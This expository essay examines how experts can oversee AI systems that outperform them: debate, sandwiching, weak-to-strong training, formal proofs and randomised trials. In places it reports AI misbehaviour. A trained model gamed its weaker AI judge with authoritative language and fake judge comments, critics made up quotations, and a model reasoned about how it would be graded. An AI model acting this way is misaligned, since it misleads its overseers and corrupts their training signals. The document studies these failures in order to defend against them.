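*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) showed the danger of rewarding an AI for winning approval, using a weaker AI in the role of the expert. The researchers trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a smaller Gemini model judged its answer correct. They also had the correct answers, but used them only to see when the judge had approved a wrong one.

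The judge's approval kept rising, while the model's accuracy rose for a time and then fell. A laboratory without the right answers to check against would have seen only the rising approval. The model had learned to use authoritative language, to claim that problems were flawed, and to insert fake comments from the judge or a critic. About 30% of the way through training, roughly 90% of its answers contained these fake comments. Researchers call this kind of behaviour reward hacking.

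Human experts would notice tricks this crude, but an AI could learn to cater to their subtler habits. The Haverford group found that chemists kept choosing popular amines that worked no better than rare ones. An AI trained on those chemists' approval would probably learn to propose popular amines.

Experts can also catch a smaller share of an AI's mistakes even when their own skill hasn't changed. Suppose an AI makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 proposals, and experts can spot 60 of them. Developers use the experts' corrections to train a new version, which makes only 5 of the mistakes experts can spot but still makes the 40 they can't. The share of mistakes that experts catch falls from 60% to 11% (5 of 45). This is worse than the falling share of correct vetoes described earlier, which happens even if experts keep catching the same share of mistakes.

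If these experts never reject a good proposal, 40 of the 940 proposals they approved from the old version were mistaken (4.3%), compared with 40 of the 995 they approved from the new version (4.0%). The new version makes fewer than half as many mistakes, but the approved proposals are hardly any safer because nearly all the improvement was in mistakes the experts would have caught anyway.

### When the answer key is wrong

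In theoretical physics, an AI has exposed mistakes by the experts who set its test. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from physicists. A world expert in the right specialty could do a typical one in about a day or less, but the researchers doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the 50. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run programs it wrote, solved 49 of them at an average cost of under $3.

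The researchers at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they went back to the physicists who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' solutions. Astra's answer matched the corrected solution each time. The problem it did fail asked for an equation that would produce a given curve. That problem used some terms loosely, and no other model solved it either.

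The physicists could still settle these disputes because they could follow the calculation once they knew where to look, but they looked again only because Astra had disagreed with them. When an answer matched the key, both were probably right, since nobody could guess these numbers. Both could still be wrong if the physicist and the AI had made the same error, perhaps by using the same published formula. Some contributors had also used AI tools on their own problems, which could have led to shared errors.

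Errors in an answer key limit what a test can measure. If experts got 5% of the key wrong, a perfect AI would score 95%, and an AI that had learned the experts' mistakes would score 100%. A higher score near the top of the scale could mean a worse AI. Using expert consensus as the key has the same defect, as in the chest X-ray experiment that treated five radiologists' opinion as the truth.

Even a test with a perfect answer key stops being useful once AI systems get nearly everything right. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, so the test can hardly show how much better the next model is.

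### Sandwiching

To find out whether a method of oversight works, researchers need to know the truth even though the overseers don't. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra suggested arranging this with a design called sandwiching, because the AI's ability lies between those of two groups of people:

1. Choose a task that an AI does better than ordinary people but worse than experts.
2. Ask ordinary people to do the task with the AI's help, and without any help from experts.
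3. Have experts score the results, or use an answer key that experts wrote.

The non-experts stand in for the experts of a future in which AI has surpassed them. If some way of working with the AI brings the non-experts close to the experts' accuracy, it might also help experts oversee a stronger AI.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes an early test of such oversight at Anthropic. People chatted with an unreliable language model while answering multiple-choice questions, either from specialised exams or about a long story that they had only five minutes to read. They scored about ten percentage points higher than the model alone. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) found no such advantage on questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, where participants were unlikely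 to know anything that the model didn't.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (Bowman and colleagues) | 57% | 66% | 75% |
| Long story, five minutes (Bowman and colleagues) | 49% | 67% | 77% |
| Law, medicine and Lojban, by chatting (Recchia and colleagues) | 55% | 75% | 71% |
| Law, surgery and Lojban, with online research (Recchia and colleagues) | 73% | 75% | 74% |

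Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the earlier data and found that, on the exam questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. That could be partly because hard questions take longer, but it also suggests a simple strategy of answering the question yourself if you know the answer and otherwise copying the model.

Some arithmetic shows how far that strategy could go. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of four-option questions and guesses the rest, while the model is right 60% of the time on every kind of question:

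person alone = 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 55%  
person copying the model when unsure = 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.60 = 76%

These figures are close to the real ones for the exam questions, even though this person never catches the model's mistakes on questions they can't answer themselves. If the model is right 95% of the time, the same strategy gives 97%, so the person adds only two percentage points. The person contributes knowledge that the model lacks, and that contribution shrinks as models learn more.

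In the experiment with online research, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answer to each of 48 questions and then spent about 20 minutes checking it. On average, their research made them more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. They seem to have taken support for any part of the answer as support for its conclusion. Half of them also received a model-written list of points to check, but did no better than the others. In the chat experiment, people who first read the AI's arguments for both possible answers did better on the questions that the model got wrong, though not clearly better overall.

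The same pattern is more obvious with later models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, novices with access to language models outscored unaided experts on three of the four biology tests that experts also took. The models alone often scored even higher than these novices. A sandwiching experiment on such a test would no longer have experts who outperform the AI to score its answers.

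### Debate between AIs

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that AIs could help people check other AIs by arguing. Two equally capable systems defend opposite answers to a question, each replying to the other, and a person or a weaker AI decides which is right. Developers can then reward the winner in training, in the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose.

Debate could let a judge settle an argument that is far too long to read. Suppose an AI supports a false claim with 1,024 steps, one of which is wrong. Its opponent identifies the half that contains the error, then the half of that half, and after ten rounds the judge has to examine only one step. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with limited time can decide any problem in PSPACE if both sides argue perfectly. PSPACE is the very large class of problems that a computer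 can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds that inspecting very little of the transcript can be enough, even for complex tasks.

Real judges benefit less from debate. In experiments before 2025, debate helped most when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, and gave no consistent benefit when the judge had all the information. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people on claims about ten scientific and technological developments outside their expertise, such as supersonic airliners. Each judge chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one statement, and that statement was wrong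 half the time, accuracy went from 51% to 49%.

The improvement was statistically significant, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% that guessing would give. The percentages imply that 53 of 92 judges ended up right, and 92 people guessing at random would do at least as well about 9% of the time. The judges in the debates also started with more false beliefs than those who heard a single AI, so they had more to correct. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, gave a better result, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. AI judges improved much less consistently. GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be chance.

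Kenton and colleagues tested debate as a method of training. They added a critic to the experiment in which the Gemini model had learned to fool its judge. The same model played both parts, and the critic earned whatever reward the solver lost. With the critic, the judge remained about as accurate as before for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak instead of falling. The peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained the model on the right answers. So debate recovered a little under half of what the weak judge had cost:

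(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

This is the most encouraging recent result, but the method needed careful adjustment. In early trials the critic won almost every time by writing at great length, which impressed the judge, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. They think that without such limits, debate training leads by default to fooling the judge. With an even weaker judge, the critic made up quotations, although letting the solver reply repaired much of the damage. All the questions were mathematical, and nobody yet knows whether debate would work as well in training where no answer is available to check against.

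### Flaws that neither side can find

The halving trick works only if the honest debater can locate the error. A dishonest debater may be able to build a long argument whose flaw neither side can find, even though the honest debater can tell that the conclusion is false. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Suppose it has 1,000 steps, each of which looks 99.9% certain. If the doubts are independent, the chance that every step is right is only 37% (0.999^1000), yet a judge who examines any one step will find almost nothing to object to.

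In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover–estimator debate as an answer. One AI breaks its claim into smaller ones, and a second estimates how likely each is to be true, so the second AI doesn't have to identify the faulty step. They proved that this works under certain conditions. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists it among the theoretical results on debate, alongside experiments by Engels and colleagues on how well oversight works as the gap in ability grows. In those experiments, AI models of different strengths played four oversight games. For a given gap, the weaker side had the best chance of success in debate, but its chance fell in every game as the stronger side improved.

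Scientific arguments may be especially prone to hidden flaws. A case for making a drug can depend on hundreds of measurements, and one contaminated sample could undermine it without causing a visible error in the reasoning.

### Can tacit knowledge enter a debate?

Debaters can exchange only words, so tacit knowledge is hard to use as evidence. If a chemist with reliable instincts dislikes a molecule but can't explain why, an honest debater has no argument to quote, while its opponent can give many fluent reasons for making the molecule. A debate could therefore lead a company to overrule sound hunches more often than it does now.

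Tacit knowledge can still enter the debate indirectly. If the chemist is the judge, the hunch can influence the verdict, but so can the chemist's prejudices. A debater could also cite the chemist's record, for example that 16 of the last 20 unexplained rejections tested by the laboratory were right. The judge can weigh such a record without knowing what the chemist senses. The physicist who feels that a fuel capsule is positioned wrongly could at least report that something is wrong, but the AIs could not argue about the details until somebody had measured them.

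None of the 2026 debate experiments described here tested this, because they used facts, programs, puzzles or mathematics. A trial with a different purpose suggests that hands-on knowledge is hard to convey in text. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), novices attempted biology tasks in a laboratory, some with language models and some without. The models helped people get started and progress further, but did not help more of them complete the core tasks. So few people in either group finished that the trial could have missed a benefit, and models have improved since.

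### One critic may be enough

A single AI critique may be enough to help a judge, without a full debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one AI solve programming problems or visual puzzles and another say whether it agreed. A weaker AI then judged the solution. In three of the five combinations of models they tried, adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that weights right and wrong solutions equally. It made no difference in the other two.

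The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what it said. In the unsuccessful pairs, judges checked less once a critic was present and summarised its objections as if they were testimony. The same probably applies to scientists reading an AI's critique. A chemist warned that a reagent will attack the ester group can use the warning to check that group, but simply believing it is risky. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so one independent critique gave most of the benefit with less work.

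Five combinations are too few to establish a rule. A laboratory would need known answers to find out whether its critic is better than its judge, and it has none for problems that no expert can solve. Elasky and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. One of those studies found that larger models were better critics but also produced work that was harder to criticise, so more capable AI doesn't automatically make oversight easier. AI judges also rarely reject anything, as the study of scientific hypotheses showed.

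### Learning from a weaker teacher

Weak-to-strong training approaches the problem differently, by asking whether an AI can learn to do better than the people who teach it. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the experiment in 2023, with a weak AI model in place of the people:

1. The weak model labels a set of examples and gets some of them wrong.
2. The researchers train a stronger model on those labels.
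3. They compare it with its weak teacher, and with the same strong model trained on correct labels.

The stronger models often did better than their teachers. This is possible because a capable model has already learned a good deal in earlier training, so the labels may only need to specify the task.

A model trained on an expert's labels could avoid the expert's random mistakes but still repeat the consistent ones. Suppose a chemist labels molecules as stable or unstable and is wrong 20% of the time at random. Most labels for any type of molecule are still right, so a model that learns the usual label for each type could be almost 100% accurate. But if the chemist is always wrong about the same fifth of the types, a model that learns the labels perfectly is only 80% accurate. A rule like Walters's, which excluded every molecule with a certain carbon linkage, produces consistent errors.

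In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model teaches a strong one only by criticising its answers, without labelling them or supplying its own. This improved the strong model on tests of reasoning and alignment. The method suits science because an expert who can't judge a 20-step synthesis may still see that one intermediate would decompose in water. However, mistakes that no expert can see would still go uncorrected.

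No method is clearly best. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) compares debate with using a hierarchy of AI evaluators and with checking an AI's reasoning step by step, and says it is too early to rank them. Checking each step has worked well in mathematics, where a step is often plainly right or wrong, but much open-ended work has no such steps.

### Checking again is not enough

A scientist usually has to check one AI's answer without a rival AI to argue with it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) analyses this situation as a series of checks. How far the scientist can rely on the result depends on how often a check passes a false claim, and on how often the person carries the check out wrongly. If these rates are p and q, then in a simple version with independent checks

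chance that a false claim survives k checks ≤ (p + q)^k

With p = 30% and q = 10%, a false claim has at most a 40% chance of surviving one check and about a 1% chance of surviving five, but the 1% figure assumes the checks are independent. If a claim survives because nobody understands that kind of error, it will survive the next four checks too, and the figure stays at 40%. Asking four more experts with the same training may not help much either.

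*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) similarly concludes that, in training, AI systems can learn from automatic evaluators with less and less human input, but only as far as the evidence behind the evaluation is valid and independent. The best checks on scientific AI would therefore not depend on any expert's understanding.

### Machine-checked proofs

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Few people could quickly find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633, but anybody can multiply 89 by 97. Mathematicians can make any proof checkable by writing it in a formal language such as Lean. A program then checks whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The program needs no insight into the problem, and an AI's persuasive style has no effect on it.

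AI systems have used formal proofs to settle questions that had defeated every expert. Chandra and colleagues cite OpenAI's September 2026 formal proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time, which was a Millennium Prize problem. They also cite a Lean proof of a long-standing conjecture about percolation, the way connections spread through a random network. In some cases the people who prompted the AI had no formal mathematical training, but they didn't need to understand a proof to know that it was correct.

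People still have to check that a theorem's formal statement means what they think it means, because a proof of the wrong theorem is no use. The statement is usually far shorter than its proof, so an expert can read it. The greater limit is that most scientific claims aren't theorems. A computer can confirm that a set of equations predicts a molecule will bind to a protein, but not that the equations describe what happens in a patient.

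### Experiments and randomised trials

An experiment can show that an AI is right when every expert thought it was wrong. It can also rank an AI above all the experts, which an expert consensus can't do. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) used this kind of test for AI research in *TasteVal*. They set eight tasks, such as choosing data to train a language model, and asked people and AI models to decide which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A separate AI, the same for everyone, wrote the code. They scored the final product on hidden test data, without asking anyone whether the choices had looked sensible.

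Twenty-four experienced researchers attempted the tasks, and the best human attempt at each one served as the standard. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, reaching the same result in less than half the computing time. The uncertainty is large (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), but even the lower end is above the human standard. The model also cost about a thirtieth as much as the average expert.

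Jaffe and Sherburn could measure this because each attempt took at most 120 hours and gave a clear score. Drug chemists may wait months for a round of results, and clinical trials can take years. An AI that works through thousands of ideas a week will produce far more than anyone can test, and its developers may replace it before the results arrive. A trial would still show whether the drug works, but it would be weaker evidence of whether to trust the next version's proposals.

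With randomised trials, people can judge an AI's advice by what happens to patients, without following its reasoning. Trials can also correct impressions from easier tests. Novices with AI had outscored experts on written biology questions, but the laboratory trial found no comparable improvement in what novices could complete by hand. Rare harms are harder to detect. By the rule of thumb given earlier, a trial would need about 3,000 patients without a case to show that a harm affects fewer than one in 1,000.

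Some experiments are too dangerous to run. One of the topics in Carro and colleagues' debates was mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary cells. If an AI argued that such an organism would be harmless outside the laboratory, nobody could responsibly release one to find out. People would have to rely on partial evidence and arguments, so they would again face the problem of judging those arguments.

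A system can also do well in a test for the wrong reasons. Jaffe and Sherburn had to look for attempts that broke the rules, most often by training on data reserved for checking. They found none among the final submissions of the newest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes cases in which a model reasons about how its work will be graded, and warns that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability" in other settings. An AI may behave differently once scientists stop measuring it.

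### What is left for the expert?

Many scientists think experts will remain essential even if AI surpasses them at technical work. Chandra and colleagues take this view of physics because a calculation with a definite answer comes late in research, after somebody has chosen a question and made it calculable. In their experience, current AI agents are poor at switching to a better problem when the original one proves too hard, and when asked for new problems, they dwell on details that physicists find dull. The researchers say these agents lack "taste", which they acknowledge they can't quantify.

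The opposing view is that human oversight often reassures people without protecting them. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that the great majority of studies show people don't reliably correct algorithms' errors. It says that rules requiring human oversight therefore create a false sense of security and let the companies and officials responsible for an algorithm avoid blame for the harm it does. The article concerns government decisions and predates today's AI, but a laboratory could make the same mistake by having a chemist sign off on proposals the chemist can't assess.

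*TasteVal* weakens part of the argument from taste, because the best model outperformed experts at choosing and interpreting experiments. But Jaffe and Sherburn gave everyone the problem in advance, so they didn't test whether AI can choose problems worth solving. No experiment can settle whether a problem is interesting, because that depends partly on what people want to know.

Experts have a stronger case for a role in oversight when they know facts the AI lacks. A technician who knows that a freezer failed over the weekend can correct an AI that is better at every kind of reasoning, because the AI has no record of the failure. The technician only has to report the failure, and doesn't need a veto or the ability to judge the AI's plan. This role will shrink as laboratories add sensors and keep better records. Until then, a laboratory has good reason to ask its staff what the AI may not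 know before asking whether they agree with its plan.

More knowledge doesn't settle which goals people should pursue or which risks they should accept. If an AI correctly predicts that a drug will prevent ten deaths in every 1,000 patients and cause two, somebody still has to decide whether that is acceptable and whether patients may refuse the drug. Patients, regulators and the public have at least as good a claim to make those decisions as a chemist does, and experts can help by explaining what the choice involves.

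That division of labour still depends on the facts being right. People who approve a drug based on an AI's estimate of two deaths in 1,000 unknowingly accept ten times that risk if the true number is 20. They can choose the goal and still lose control of the result unless a trial or another independent check has tested the AI's figures.
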